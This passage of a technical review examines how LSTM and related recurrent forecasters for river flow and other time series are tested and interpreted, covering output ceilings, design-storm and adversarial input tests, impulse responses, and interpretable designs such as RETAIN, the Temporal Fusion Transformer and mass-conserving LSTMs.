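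None of these networks forecasts a measured series. River models are harder to analyze this way than the simpler tasks, because fixed points exist only for a constant input and the weather changes every day. One could hold the inputs at typical January values, find the fixed and slow points, and repeat this for April. But a cell that stores snow should keep filling for as long as it snows, so the useful points may be slow ones or may not exist. Sussillo and Barak deliberately chose simple tasks and left open whether the method would work on harder ones. Wang and Gupta's two-cell LSTMs would be a good place to start, because their full state is only two cell values and two hidden values.

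## What faults can hide behind an accurate forecast record?

A score such as the NSE covers only the weather that occurred during the test years. A network can score well in those years and still have a fault that appears only in an unusually heavy storm, in a warmer climate or when a rain gauge is slightly wrong. Researchers have found such faults in accurate LSTMs by reading the weights and gates or by changing the inputs and measuring the effect on the forecast.

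### A ceiling on the forecast

If the output layer of an LSTM is a plain weighted sum, the forecast cannot rise above a fixed level, however much it rains. Each hidden value $h_j$ is an output gate times a tanh, so it lies between −1 and 1. The forecast is $y = b + w_1 h_1 + \dots + w_n h_n$. Each term $w_j h_j$ stays below $|w_j|$, even when the hidden value has the same sign as its weight. Therefore

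$$y < b + |w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|$$

With two hidden values, weights of 3 and −2 and a bias of 1, the ceiling is 1 + 3 + 2 = 6. The forecast comes close to 6 only if the first hidden value is near 1 and the second is near −1, and no rainfall can push it all the way. Developers usually rescale flows before training, so this number has to be converted back. If the flow has a mean of 2 millimetres per day and a standard deviation of 4, the ceiling is 2 + 4 × 6 = 26 millimetres per day. (Hydrologists often divide a river's flow by the area of its catchment, which gives it the same unit as rain.)

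The weights are fixed after training, so anyone who has the network can compute its ceiling without river data. *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin* (Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues, 2024) reports such ceilings for 531 American catchments. Only ten flows in the test period exceeded the ceiling of a network trained on all the catchments together. With a separate network for each catchment, more than 6,000 flows exceeded their network's ceiling. Training on larger floods produces larger output weights, so a network trained on a single quiet river has a low ceiling. Of 150 recent papers surveyed in the study, 122 used networks trained on single catchments.

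### Design storms in Switzerland

In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) examined how high an accurate network's predictions can go. They trained an LSTM with 64 cells on ten years of data from 196 Swiss catchments, and repeated the training five times from different random weights. The LSTM's median NSE over a later five-year test period was 0.84. A hybrid model, in which a neural network sets the parameters of a physical model, scored 0.79. HBV, a widely used conceptual model that the researchers calibrated separately for each catchment, scored 0.64.

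The highest flow the LSTM could predict was 73 millimetres per day, averaged over the five networks, even though the training data included a flood of 183 millimetres per day on the Chli Schliere stream in August 2005. Flows exceeded 73 millimetres per day on 66 days in the training data, about 0.01 per cent of the total. These are the days when people most need a flood warning, but each catchment has roughly one every thirty years, so they have little influence on a median score over five years.

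Baste and colleagues tested the network in heavier storms using design storms, the estimates of extreme rain that engineers use to plan infrastructure. The Swiss weather service publishes the amounts expected once in 50, 100 or 300 years at its stations. The researchers chose 25 catchments with a suitable station and picked 201 days of very heavy rain. They replaced that rain with the published amounts, either in one day or spread over three or five days, and left the other weather inputs unchanged.

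The LSTM's highest flow was 60 millimetres per day, after 304 millimetres of rain in one day. Even 1,000 millimetres of rain a day for three or five days did not push it higher. In the three one-day events with the most runoff, the 300-year storm brought 39 per cent more rain than the 50-year storm, but the LSTM's flow rose by only 6 per cent, while the hybrid model's rose by 51 per cent. For the event with the most runoff in each of the 25 catchments, rain rose by 43 per cent, the LSTM's flow by 25 per cent and the hybrid's by 48 per cent.

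In the LSTM, the share of rain that reached the river fell as storms grew. Hydrologists generally expect this share to rise or at least stay the same, because saturated ground absorbs less water.

A test on real storms would not have revealed the problem. With the rain that actually fell on the 201 days, the LSTM's root mean squared error was 1.08 millimetres per day, lower than the hybrid's 1.22. An attribution might not have revealed it either. Integrated gradients with a dry day as the baseline would probably attribute most of the 60 millimetres to the storm, which would look sensible to a duty officer even if the true flow were twice as high. Plain saliency could be more useful here, because a gradient near zero for the day's rain would show that more rain could hardly raise the forecast.

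In the design storms, Baste and colleagues changed the rain but not the temperature or sunshine, and they acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of extreme rain from that of an unfamiliar combination of inputs. The hybrid model only estimates what the rivers would do, and its highest flow, 144 millimetres per day, was also below the flood in the training data. But the LSTM's limit is a fault even without this comparison, because real Swiss rivers have exceeded 60 millimetres per day.

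### Why the gates kept the rain out

The ceiling of 73 does not explain why the forecasts stopped at 60. One possible cause is that the memory cells were saturated, because adding to an already large cell value hardly changes the hidden value. Baste and colleagues counted a cell as saturated if the absolute value of its tanh was at least 0.9. During the one-day design storms, about 41 to 75 per cent of the cells were saturated, and this share barely changed as the storms became heavier. Even 1,000 millimetres of rain in a day did not bring the cells close to full saturation, so many could still respond to more rain.

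The LSTM's equations partly explain this. Neither the input gate nor the candidate can exceed 1 in size, so a single day can add at most 1 to a cell, whether it brings 100 or 1,000 millimetres of rain. A cell's value must reach about 1.47 before its tanh reaches 0.9, so an empty cell can't become saturated in one day. It can over three days, and saturation increased substantially in the three-day storms.

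The gates can also respond to heavier rain by letting in less of it. Baste and colleagues found that most one-day design storms never reached the memory, because the input gate filtered out the new rain or the forget gate discarded most of the stored information. For example, suppose that a day with $P$ millimetres of rain gives an input gate of $\sigma(2 - 0.02P)$ and a candidate of $\tanh(0.02P)$:

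| Rain, mm | Input gate | Candidate | Added to the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 200 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

The candidate has almost reached its maximum at 100 millimetres of rain, but the gate continues to close as rainfall increases beyond that, so the heaviest storm adds the least to the memory. If the training data contain almost no days with 200 millimetres of rain, they produce few errors that training could use to correct this.

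The ceiling of 73 can be read from the weights, but the researchers needed the design storms to find the lower limit of 60. They had to examine the gates during those storms to explain that limit.

### More cells, more data and other remedies

Baste and colleagues also trained single networks with 256 cells, including one on both Swiss and American data. All flows in the table are in millimetres per day.

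| Model | Ceiling | Highest simulated flow | Highest flow in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 64 cells, Swiss data | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| LSTM, 256 cells, Swiss data | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| LSTM, 256 cells, Swiss and American data | 194 | 110 | 299 |
| Hybrid model, Swiss data | none | 144 | 183 |

More cells and more data raised the highest simulated flow, but by much less than they raised the ceiling. The larger networks' response still flattened as the storms grew. A network with a high ceiling may therefore still be unable to forecast a large flood.

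The researchers also added a penalty for the largest single error to the training objective. This raised the 64-cell network's ceiling to about 101, but the simulated floods did not rise to match, and the median NSE fell to 0.75.

An sLSTM had a lower ceiling, at about 66, and simulated lower floods, even though its exponential input gate lets one very wet day replace almost everything in a cell. Its hidden values have the same bounds as an LSTM's, because $c_t/n_t$ is a weighted average of candidates that all lie between −1 and 1. When the researchers replaced the tanh in an ordinary LSTM with a function that has no upper limit, training became unstable.

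Baste and colleagues believe that better training could overcome the problem, since nothing prevents the output weights from growing. They suggest that training may favour common flows because fitting the few extreme ones would make forecasts of the rest less accurate. Until the problem is fixed, an agency that knows its network cannot forecast above 60 could read a forecast near 60 as "60 or more".

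### Warm days that raise the river

A network can also respond in the wrong direction. To test for this, one can measure its impulse response, which is the effect of a brief change in one input on the forecasts that follow. In the three-day rain network, one extra centimetre of rain raises that day's forecast by 1, the next day's by 0.8 and the day after's by 0.64. For any other model, one can run it twice, with and without the change, and subtract:

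$$r_k = \hat{y}_{t+k}(\text{with the change on day } t) - \hat{y}_{t+k}(\text{without it})$$

For the rain network, this gives the same sequence on every date. In an LSTM, the response can differ from one date to another because it can depend on the size of the change and on what the memory already holds.

In *Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models*, Bayati, Ameli and Razavi (2026) studied an LSTM in 672 North American catchments where it predicted flow well. They extracted impulse responses that vary with the size of the input change, the delay and the date. The inputs were precipitation, temperature and potential evapotranspiration (the amount of water that would evaporate and pass through plants if the supply were unlimited).

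In more than 70 per cent of the catchments fed mainly by rain, a short rise in temperature increased the simulated flow and made the river respond faster, even without rain. Where there is little snow to melt, warmth should, if anything, lower the flow by increasing evaporation. In catchments fed mainly by snow, the network often treated potential evapotranspiration as a cause of meltwater. Sunny, warm days increase both evaporation and melting, so relying on this correlation can produce accurate forecasts even though evaporation removes water from the catchment.

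Bayati and colleagues discuss several possible causes. Temperature and flow may follow the same seasonal pattern without one causing the other. A network trained on both snowy and rainy catchments may apply what it learned from one kind to the other. Training may also favour simple correlations over complicated mechanisms, or the inputs may omit something that matters. For instance, if a warm front brings rain that the gauges miss, the network could learn to associate the warmth itself with higher flow.

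The finding does not directly show how the network would respond to a warmer climate, because real warming raises temperature and potential evapotranspiration together, not temperature alone. The network might predict slightly more flow in response to higher temperature and a larger drop in response to higher potential evapotranspiration, which would give a sensible net decrease. Testing this would require changing both inputs together.

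Tests of behaviour revealed this fault, since measuring impulse responses requires only inputs and outputs. Inspecting the network's memory could have been falsely reassuring. Probes have recovered snow depth from the cells of an accurate LSTM, but a network could represent the right amount of snow and still predict melt in response to the wrong input.

### Testing in a warmer period

In *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026) used real weather from a warmer period instead of artificial inputs. They trained an LSTM, a hybrid model and HBV on data from 1960 to 1990, then tested them on those years and on the warmer period, 2000 to 2023. The LSTM was the most accurate, with a median NSE of 0.74 to 0.79, against 0.68 to 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.53 to 0.56 for HBV. However, the LSTM's NSE fell by 0.04 to 0.05 in the warmer period, compared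 with at most 0.03 for the hybrid and 0.02 to 0.03 for HBV.

The drop is small, and anyone choosing a model by its NSE would still choose the LSTM. However, the LSTM exaggerated the effect of the changing climate. Measured mean flows fell by 4.6 to 9.4 per cent between the two periods, while the LSTM's fell by 8.5 to 12.6 per cent. Measured high flows fell by 3.6 to 9.7 per cent, and the LSTM's by 7.0 to 13.4 per cent. Bohl and colleagues trace this mainly to the network's response to temperature. The other two models matched the measured changes well, but all three lost more accuracy in snow-dominated catchments than elsewhere, and by similar amounts.

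These results need not conflict with those of Bayati and colleagues, whose network predicted more flow when it became warmer. The two groups used different networks, and a warm day is a different test from a warm decade. A network could respond wrongly to both. Again, the researchers found the fault by testing behaviour, and the test did not identify which part of the network caused it.

### Comparing the model with the river

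The impulse responses reported by Bayati and colleagues conflict with hydrological theory, but the theory may be wrong for some catchments. Kirchner (2026), in *Assessing behavior and performance of deep learning models using dynamic fingerprints*, recommends extracting the same relationship from the model's output and from real measurements, then comparing the two. Kirchner and others first proposed this approach in 1996, for conventional models. Kirchner argues that researchers train and test both conventional and deep learning models almost entirely by how closely they fit the measured flow, which reveals some aspects of the models' behaviour and obscures others.

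Suppose 10 millimetres of rain raise the next day's measured flow by 1 millimetre on dry ground and 5 on wet ground, while a network predicts rises of 2 and 4. If dry and wet days are equally common, the measured and predicted rises both average 3 millimetres, and the network could still score well. But the comparison would show that it predicts too little flow when rain falls on wet ground, which is when floods are most likely.

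Kirchner extracts these relationships with a statistical method called Ensemble Rainfall-Runoff Analysis. It estimates how flow responds to rain at each delay after it falls, and lets that response vary with how hard it rains and how wet the ground is. The method works on real weather, so it does not have to feed the network strange combinations of inputs.

A similar comparison for temperature could clarify the results of Bayati and colleagues. If measured flow also rises after warm days without rain, the network has learned a real pattern, although it may still be wrong to treat warmth as the cause. Otherwise, the pattern exists only in the network. But the method can't replace design storms, because no measurements exist for storms heavier than those on record.

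### Small errors in the inputs

Neural networks that classify images can fail when someone makes tiny, carefully chosen changes to the input. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Hydrological Models* (2026) tests whether river models have the same weakness, using an LSTM and HBV in 1,347 German catchments. The researchers changed the inputs with the fast gradient sign method:

$$X_\epsilon = X + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X J\big)$$

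Here $X$ contains the daily precipitation, temperature and potential evapotranspiration, and $J$ is the model's error. The gradient $\nabla_X J$ gives the direction in which each input must move to increase the error. The method moves every input by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in that direction. If the true value in the rain network is below the forecast of 4.2, the method raises the rain on all three days. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the forecast rises by 0.2 × (0.64 + 0.8 + 1) ≈ 0.49.

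For the German rivers, the researchers also used 0.2, which changes precipitation by 0.2 millimetres a day and temperature by 0.2 °C. These changes are well within the uncertainty of the data, since the precipitation dataset differs from gauge measurements by 1 to 2 millimetres a day on average. The LSTM's median Kling–Gupta efficiency fell from 0.833 to 0.728, and HBV's fell from 0.681 to 0.517. The LSTM's median score with the altered inputs was still higher than HBV's with the original ones.

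HBV was less accurate to begin with, so the researchers also compared catchments where the two models had similar initial scores. Where those scores were between 0.8 and 0.9, the median drop was 0.075 for the LSTM and 0.117 for HBV. The LSTM's drop was smaller in every other group too. Both models were generally more vulnerable in dry catchments.

Catastrophic failures were rare, and errors mostly grew in proportion to the size of the change, $\epsilon$. In one catchment, the researchers examined the LSTM's 254 hidden values. Most of their averages changed almost in proportion to $\epsilon$, and only a few changed much. This matched the forecasts' steady response and revealed no separate fault.

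This is good evidence against the fear that a small measurement error will make an LSTM fail wildly. The test was demanding because it pushed every input in a harmful direction every day. But the result does not contradict the faults other researchers found. As the paper acknowledges, a model that always predicts zero flow would be perfectly robust. An LSTM that has stopped responding to extreme rain would also be very robust to small errors in that rain. A network could respond to warmth in the wrong direction, but so weakly that a change of 0.2 °C does little harm. Small changes to ordinary weather also cannot show how a model behaves in a storm unlike any in its records.

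### From the forecast to the decision

People act on forecasts, so it also matters whether a change in the forecast changes what they do. In *Interpretability in Safety-Critical Financial Trading Systems*, Deza, Travers and colleagues (2021) tested both the forecasts and the trades based on them. They trained DeepAR to forecast the daily price changes of eight American stocks from past prices and the tone of Twitter posts. Their simple trading rule was to buy shares in the morning if the forecast gain passed a threshold and sell them at the end of the day.

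They searched for harmful inputs as follows:

1. Choose one parameter of the forecast distribution, such as its mean or its spread, and a direction in which to move it.
2. For each past day, find the input that has the largest gradient for that parameter.
3. Move this input slightly in the chosen direction. If that would take it outside its historical range, use the input with the next largest gradient.
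4. Repeat the search a set number of times.

For the software company Autodesk, the forecast error increased in all six versions of the test, which moved each of three parameters up or down. The trading results were much less consistent. A cautious rule that traded only on unusually large forecast gains returned 2.2 per cent with the original inputs, but between a loss of 6.6 per cent and a gain of 10.3 per cent with the altered ones. A worse forecast can prevent a trade that would have lost money, or leave the decision unchanged if it stays on the same side of the rule's threshold.

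Raising the mean forecast caused the clearest harm. For the cable company Charter Communications, it increased the share of days with a trade from 40.0 to 74.7 per cent and lowered the average return per trade from 0.32 to 0.17 per cent. The method combines both approaches by using the network's gradients to find suitable inputs and then testing how the whole system behaves. But it checks each input's range separately, so some combinations may still be unrealistic.

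These forecasters also did poorly on data from after the training period, a more basic fault that an ordinary test was enough to reveal. For Autodesk, the simplest trading rule returned 6,148 per cent on the training data but lost 11.3 per cent on later data. The network predicted the direction of the price correctly on 46.3 per cent of the later days, while giving the same answer every day would have been right on 52.6 per cent.

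A flood warning also depends on a threshold. Suppose an agency using the rain network issues a warning when the forecast reaches 5. The altered inputs that add 0.49 would raise a forecast of 4.2 to 4.69, which triggers no warning, but would raise one of 4.8 to 5.29 and cause a false alarm. A robustness test for a flood model should therefore count false and missed warnings as well as measure the error in the flow.

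## Can a recurrent forecaster be made interpretable by design?

Researchers found the faults described above by testing finished networks. Developers can instead try to build a network whose parts a person can read. Input-cell attention is a modest step, since it gives early inputs a larger gradient but still relies on saliency for the explanation. In more ambitious designs, the network's own weights or stored quantities are meant to be the explanation.

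### RETAIN

In medicine, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, predicted heart failure from records of patients' visits to the doctor. An ordinary recurrent network would mix all the visits in its state. RETAIN uses recurrent networks only to decide how much each visit and each variable counts:

1. Multiply the variables $x_j$ recorded at visit $j$ by a matrix $E$ to obtain a vector $v_j = E x_j$.
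2. Run one recurrent network over these vectors, from the latest visit back to the earliest, to obtain a positive weight $\alpha_j$ for each visit. The weights sum to 1.
3. Run a second recurrent network in the same direction to obtain a vector $\beta_j$ for each visit, with entries between −1 and 1.
4. Add up $\alpha_j\,(\beta_j \odot v_j)$ over all visits, multiply the sum by output weights $W$ and add a constant. A logistic function turns this score into a probability.

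Apart from the two sets of weights, everything before the last function is a plain sum, so one can split the score exactly among the inputs. The contribution of variable $k$ at visit $j$ is

$$\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j\, W(\beta_j \odot e_k)\, x_{j,k}$$

where $e_k$ is the column of $E$ that belongs to variable $k$.

In one patient's record, early skin complaints contributed little to the predicted risk and recent heart problems contributed a lot, as a doctor would expect. When Choi and colleagues reversed the order of the visits, the risk fell from 24.7 to 9.0 per cent, so the model was using the order.

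The formula treats $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as fixed, although both depend on the inputs. Suppose a river model uses one number per vector, with a day's weight $\alpha$ of 0.5 and an output weight of 2, and multiplies 20 millimetres of rain by an input factor of 0.1. If $\beta$ is 0.8 on a warm day, rain contributes 0.5 × 2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.6. If $\beta$ is 0.1 on a freezing day, rain contributes 0.2. Temperature could cause this whole difference through $\beta$ and still have a calculated contribution of zero, just as relevance propagation can assign no relevance to the input that opens a gate.

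When Choi and colleagues added two heart drugs to the patient's record, the predicted risk fell to 21.7 per cent. The drugs had negative contributions, but adding them also shrank the contributions of two heart conditions at the last visit, and the drugs' scores leave out that part of their effect.

### A separate memory for each variable

An ordinary LSTM blends rain, temperature and everything else in the same hidden values. To keep them apart, Guo, Lin and Antulov-Fantulin (2019), in *Exploring Interpretable LSTM Neural Networks over Multi-Variable Data*, gave each variable its own block of hidden values. For each variable, their IMV-LSTM uses attention to summarise that block over time and makes a separate forecast $\mu_n$ from the summary. A second layer of attention gives each of these forecasts a weight $p_n$, and the final forecast is

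$$\hat{y} = p_1 \mu_1 + p_2 \mu_2 + \dots + p_N \mu_N$$

If the forecasts from rain, temperature and the river's own past are 8, 3 and 5, with weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the combined forecast is 6.3.

The model has two versions. In IMV-Full, the gates depend on all variables, so temperature can still affect what the rain block stores. In IMV-Tensor, each variable has its own gates, so the model is a set of parallel LSTMs that are combined only in the second attention layer. This separates the variables more cleanly, but it would work poorly for a snowy river. The rain block would have no temperature data to distinguish rain from snow, and temperature could only change how much weight the finished rain forecast received.

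Guo and colleagues found the raw attention values hard to interpret because they varied widely between examples, so they trained a single importance score for each variable. The score combines the attention weight with how well that variable's own forecast matched the observed value. This works for summarizing past data, but tomorrow's flood has no observed value yet, so a duty officer would have only the attention weights.

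Wind speed, pressure, snow and rain ranked highest for air pollution in Beijing. Dew point ranked lower, although it is also related to pollution. Guo and colleagues suggest that the network needed only pressure because pressure and dew point are correlated. A variable can therefore have a low score and still be related to the target.

### The Temporal Fusion Transformer

*A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) names the Temporal Fusion Transformer, from a team at Google, first among its examples of interpretable forecasters. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2019) describes how it works. At each time step, a selection layer turns every variable into a vector $z_{j,t}$ and mixes the vectors:

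$$s_t = v_{1,t}\, z_{1,t} + v_{2,t}\, z_{2,t} + \dots + v_{m,t}\, z_{m,t}$$

The weights $v_{j,t}$ are positive and sum to 1. The mixtures then pass through an LSTM, one part of which reads the past while another reads inputs known for the future, such as holidays. Only after that does an attention layer combine the time steps. For a forecast $\tau$ steps ahead, it computes

$$b_\tau = \sum_n a_{n,\tau}\, u_n$$

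where $u_n$ comes from the LSTM's output at step $n$ and $a_{n,\tau}$ is the attention weight. Transformers usually run several attention calculations side by side, each with its own version of $u_n$, which makes the weights hard to compare. Here they all share one version, so one can average their weights into a single table. The developers also used only one attention layer, to keep the model explainable.

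Users can rank the variables by a trained model's selection weights. For grocery sales in Ecuador, past sales had a median weight of 0.32 among the past inputs, and national holidays had 0.22 among the future ones. The attention weights show which past time steps the model uses, and for electricity and road traffic they peaked at daily intervals.

The weight of past sales stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 for the middle 80 per cent of cases. A weight that varies so little describes the model in general but can hardly explain why one forecast was high. The weights are also never negative, so they can't show whether a variable raised or lowered the forecast. And they measure how much of each variable enters the mixture, but not how strongly later layers respond to it, which may differ greatly between variables.

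The attention weights have a different problem, because they apply to the LSTM's outputs and not directly to the input data. High attention to 1 April means high attention to the LSTM's output for that day, which may carry information about snow from January. The model also has a gated shortcut from the LSTM to the output. If training closes the gate on the attention branch, the forecast comes from the LSTM alone and the attention weights don't affect it, although they still sum to 1 and look normal on a chart.

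In the published tests, removing either the attention or the LSTM raised the loss for the 0.9 quantile by more than 6 per cent on average, so both parts contributed. On the electricity data, however, the median forecast improved without the LSTM. The shortcut's effect on a particular forecast has to be measured, partly because this model's weights scored negatively in two of the three deletion tests that Zheng and colleagues ran.

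### Do attention weights explain anything?

Researchers have argued about whether attention weights explain a network's output, mostly for recurrent networks that classify text. Suppose the three-day rain network, whose memory was 5, 4 and 4.2 on the three days, had an attention layer that made the forecast by taking a weighted average of these memories. Weights of 0, 0 and 1 give 4.2, but so do weights of 0.2, 0.8 and 0. The first set puts all the weight on the third day, and the second puts most of it on the dry second day. In both cases, most of the forecast comes from the first day's rain, which the later memories still contain.

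In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. They trained LSTMs that read text in both directions, with an attention layer on top. They argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

"Attention is not Explanation" compared an LSTM's attention weights with gradients using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The average was 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for posts about baseball and hockey. Replacing the LSTM with a simple layer that treats each word separately raised it to about 0.65 for both. Gradients in an LSTM can themselves be misleading, but measuring each word's importance by removing it gave similarly weak agreement with the attention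 weights.

Jain and Wallace then shuffled the attention weights at random and often saw little change in the output. Finally, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01, and they found very different ones for many texts. Hospital notes of patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words are enough to determine the prediction. They suspect the cause is the recurrent layer, where every word can influence every hidden state.

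Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention weights with gradients but reject their search for alternative weights. They argue that a trained network computes its attention weights from the text, whereas Jain and Wallace replaced the weights for one text at a time without showing that any trained network would produce the replacements. They also argue that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

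They ran four tests of their own. First they trained networks whose attention weights were all equal. On news articles the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention was hardly needed there and that dataset could not be used to settle the question. On the diabetes notes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained the same network from eight random starts to see how much the attention weights vary by chance. The weights varied little for short film reviews but a lot for notes of patients without diabetes, so the alternative weights found for those notes are less surprising.

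For the third test, they trained a whole network as an adversary, to make similar predictions with different attention weights. It succeeded, but its weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's did. In the last test, they gave fixed weights to a simple network that sees each word without its context. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
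|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, while the adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four datasets. Attention weights are therefore not arbitrary. But the test shows only that they mark informative words. The LSTM may have relied on other words that had already entered its hidden states, so Jain and Wallace's objection still applies for someone who wants to know what the model computed.

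According to *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), the dispute over whether attention can serve as an explanation is unlikely to end soon. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) ran experiments with people, choosing tasks where attention agrees well with other measures. They still concluded that attention does not work as an explanation.

None of these networks forecasts a time series, but the problem is probably worse in a river model. Its memory changes slowly, so neighbouring hidden states are nearly interchangeable, and so are the attention weights placed on them. RETAIN is less prone to this problem than the Temporal Fusion Transformer because it attends to single visits rather than to hidden states that mix information from several time steps.

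### Networks that conserve water

Another approach gives the memory a physical meaning. Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021), in *MC-LSTM*, changed the LSTM so that its cells hold an amount of something, such as water, that cannot appear or vanish. One step is

$$m_t = R_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, x_t, \qquad c_t = (1 - o_t) \odot m_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot m_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the day's precipitation. The entries of the input gate $i_t$ sum to 1, so all the precipitation enters the cells. The matrix $R_t$ moves water between cells, and each of its columns sums to 1, so no water is lost. The output gate $o_t$ releases a share of each cell, and the rest stays. Temperature and other inputs affect only the gates and $R_t$.

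Suppose two cells hold 10 and 20 millimetres, and 6 millimetres of rain are divided equally between them. If $R_t$ moves a tenth of the first cell into the second, the cells hold 9 + 3 = 12 and 21 + 3 = 24. With output gates of 0 and 0.25, the second cell releases 6, which leaves 12 and 18. The stored 30 millimetres and the released 6 equal the initial 30 plus the 6 of rain.

These equations contain no tanh, so the forecast has no fixed ceiling like that of an ordinary LSTM. But it cannot exceed the water the network has received. If a gauge records only 80 of the 100 millimetres that fell, a strict mass-conserving network cannot learn to correct for the shortfall, although an ordinary LSTM can.

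This may explain why results for floods conflict. Hoedt and colleagues reported what were then the best predictions of peak flows on a large American benchmark. Frame and colleagues, who studied rarer floods in 2022, found that adding the constraint to an LSTM made it less skilful at predicting extreme events. Wang and colleagues give figures for both situations in their study of a snowy Colorado basin. The last column of the table shows the error in the total volume of the highest 2 per cent of flows.

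| Network | Training data | NSE | High-flow error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | this basin | 0.73 | −10.9% |
| Strict mass-conserving LSTM | this basin | 0.68 | −25.7% |
| Relaxed version, which can add water | this basin | 0.57 | −20.0% |
| LSTM | 532 basins | 0.76 | +29.6% |
| Strict mass-conserving LSTM | 532 basins | 0.80 | +5.1% |
| Relaxed version, which can add water | 532 basins | 0.85 | −6.7% |

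When the networks were trained on this basin alone, the mass-conservation constraint made predictions of high flows worse. But the constrained networks received only 60 days of weather data while the LSTM received 180, and the shorter input is a serious handicap where snow lies all winter. When all three received 365 days and were trained on many basins, the constrained networks did better. These results are for one basin, so neither half of the table is conclusive.

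The constraint might also make a network more robust. Li and Zhao (2024), in *Robustness of the long short-term memory network in rainfall-runoff prediction*, trained networks separately for 531 American catchments, with ten random starts each and 1 to 15 years of data. With three years of data, the median Kling–Gupta efficiency was 0.580 for the mass-conserving network and 0.493 for the ordinary LSTM. With nine years, the medians were 0.660 and 0.649, and the mass-conserving network's results depended less on the random start in 73 per cent of catchments.

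The constraint thus seems to supply knowledge that the network would otherwise have to learn from data, which is useful for a river with a short record. The result is weaker evidence about an LSTM trained on hundreds of rivers at once, as Kratzert and colleagues recommend. Li and Zhao also report that precipitation's median share of the attribution rose from 45.8 to 47.3 per cent, which they count as an improvement, but such a small shift does not show that the network has learned a better model of how rivers behave.

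### Physical models with learned parameters

A hybrid model keeps more of the physics. The stores and the equations that connect them come from a hydrological model, and a neural network only sets the parameters. Wang and colleagues explain that developers train the two together, so errors in the predicted flow adjust the network through the physical equations. Water balance then holds automatically. (A cheaper alternative, adding a penalty for violations to the training objective, gives no guarantee once the model is in use.)

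Suppose a groundwater store $S_t$ releases a fraction $k$ of its contents each day:

$$Q_t = k\,S_t$$

If the store holds 50 millimetres and the network sets $k$ to 0.1, the river receives 5 millimetres. A hydrologist can check the stored amount against measurements from a well and judge whether 0.1 is reasonable for that kind of rock. It is still hard to explain why the network set $k$ to 0.1, but the unexplained part is now a single number with a known meaning. This advantage weakens if the network is allowed to change $k$ every day. Those changes could then compensate for a wrong equation elsewhere, and the amount in the store would no longer match the water it is supposed to represent.

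### Variables that an expert recognises

The designs so far make different things readable, and De Felice and colleagues offer a way to compare them. In their position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they argue that forecasters need semantic alignment in both their variables and their mechanisms, the rules that connect the variables.

With aligned variables, an engineer who has to predict a breakdown could tell what the model's hidden states mean. One value would represent overheating (a temperature currently above a critical threshold), another the thermal stress that builds up with long exposure to heat, and a third the wear that this stress causes.

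Even if a recurrent forecaster's internal values represent quantities an engineer understands, such as stress and wear, the engineer can't see how one led to the other if a dense neural network connects them. The mechanisms connecting the values are aligned if they satisfy constraints that the engineer sets, for instance that more stress never reduces wear. A simple linear rule can satisfy such constraints, but the model still isn't interpretable if the rule works on numbers with no meaning.

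Time adds a further requirement. A value that means thermal stress today must still mean thermal stress after the model has carried it forward to tomorrow. De Felice and colleagues suggest a training objective with three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forecast}} + b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{propagation}}$$

The second part compares today's concepts with labelled values, and the third does the same for future steps. The third part helps keep the concepts' meaning from drifting, so an engineer who sees a wrong stress value could correct it once and have the correction carry through to all later steps.

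By this standard, RETAIN and the Temporal Fusion Transformer expose part of the calculation but do not align their hidden variables. The mass-conserving LSTM aligns one mechanism, the water balance, but the cells that hold the water are not labelled as particular stores. Wang and colleagues' networks kept the balance but discarded winter snow through the outlet meant for evaporation, so enforcing one correct rule did not make the rest of the model correct. A hybrid comes closest to the standard, at least while its stores still represent the quantities they are named for.

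De Felice and colleagues answer four opposing views, one of which is that explanations of a finished model are enough. They reply that such explanations leave users to translate them into familiar concepts and cannot guarantee that the model uses the patterns they show. This criticism is fair for attributions and probes, but less so for tests of behaviour. For example, a hydrologist can see the fault without any translation when a network predicts more flow after a warm day without snow.

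Others consider a model interpretable if its mechanisms are simple enough to analyse. De Felice and colleagues argue that this is enough only if the inputs are already the concepts that matter. A river model receives rain and temperature, which anyone understands, but a spring flood also depends on stored snow, which the model has to infer.

A more practical objection is that labelling concepts at every time step is too expensive. Suggested remedies are to use language models to propose and label concepts, and to label only some of the steps. For rivers, label quality may be a bigger problem than cost, since satellite estimates of soil moisture agreed poorly with the reference data that Lees and colleagues used. The remaining view is that alignment reduces accuracy.

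### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

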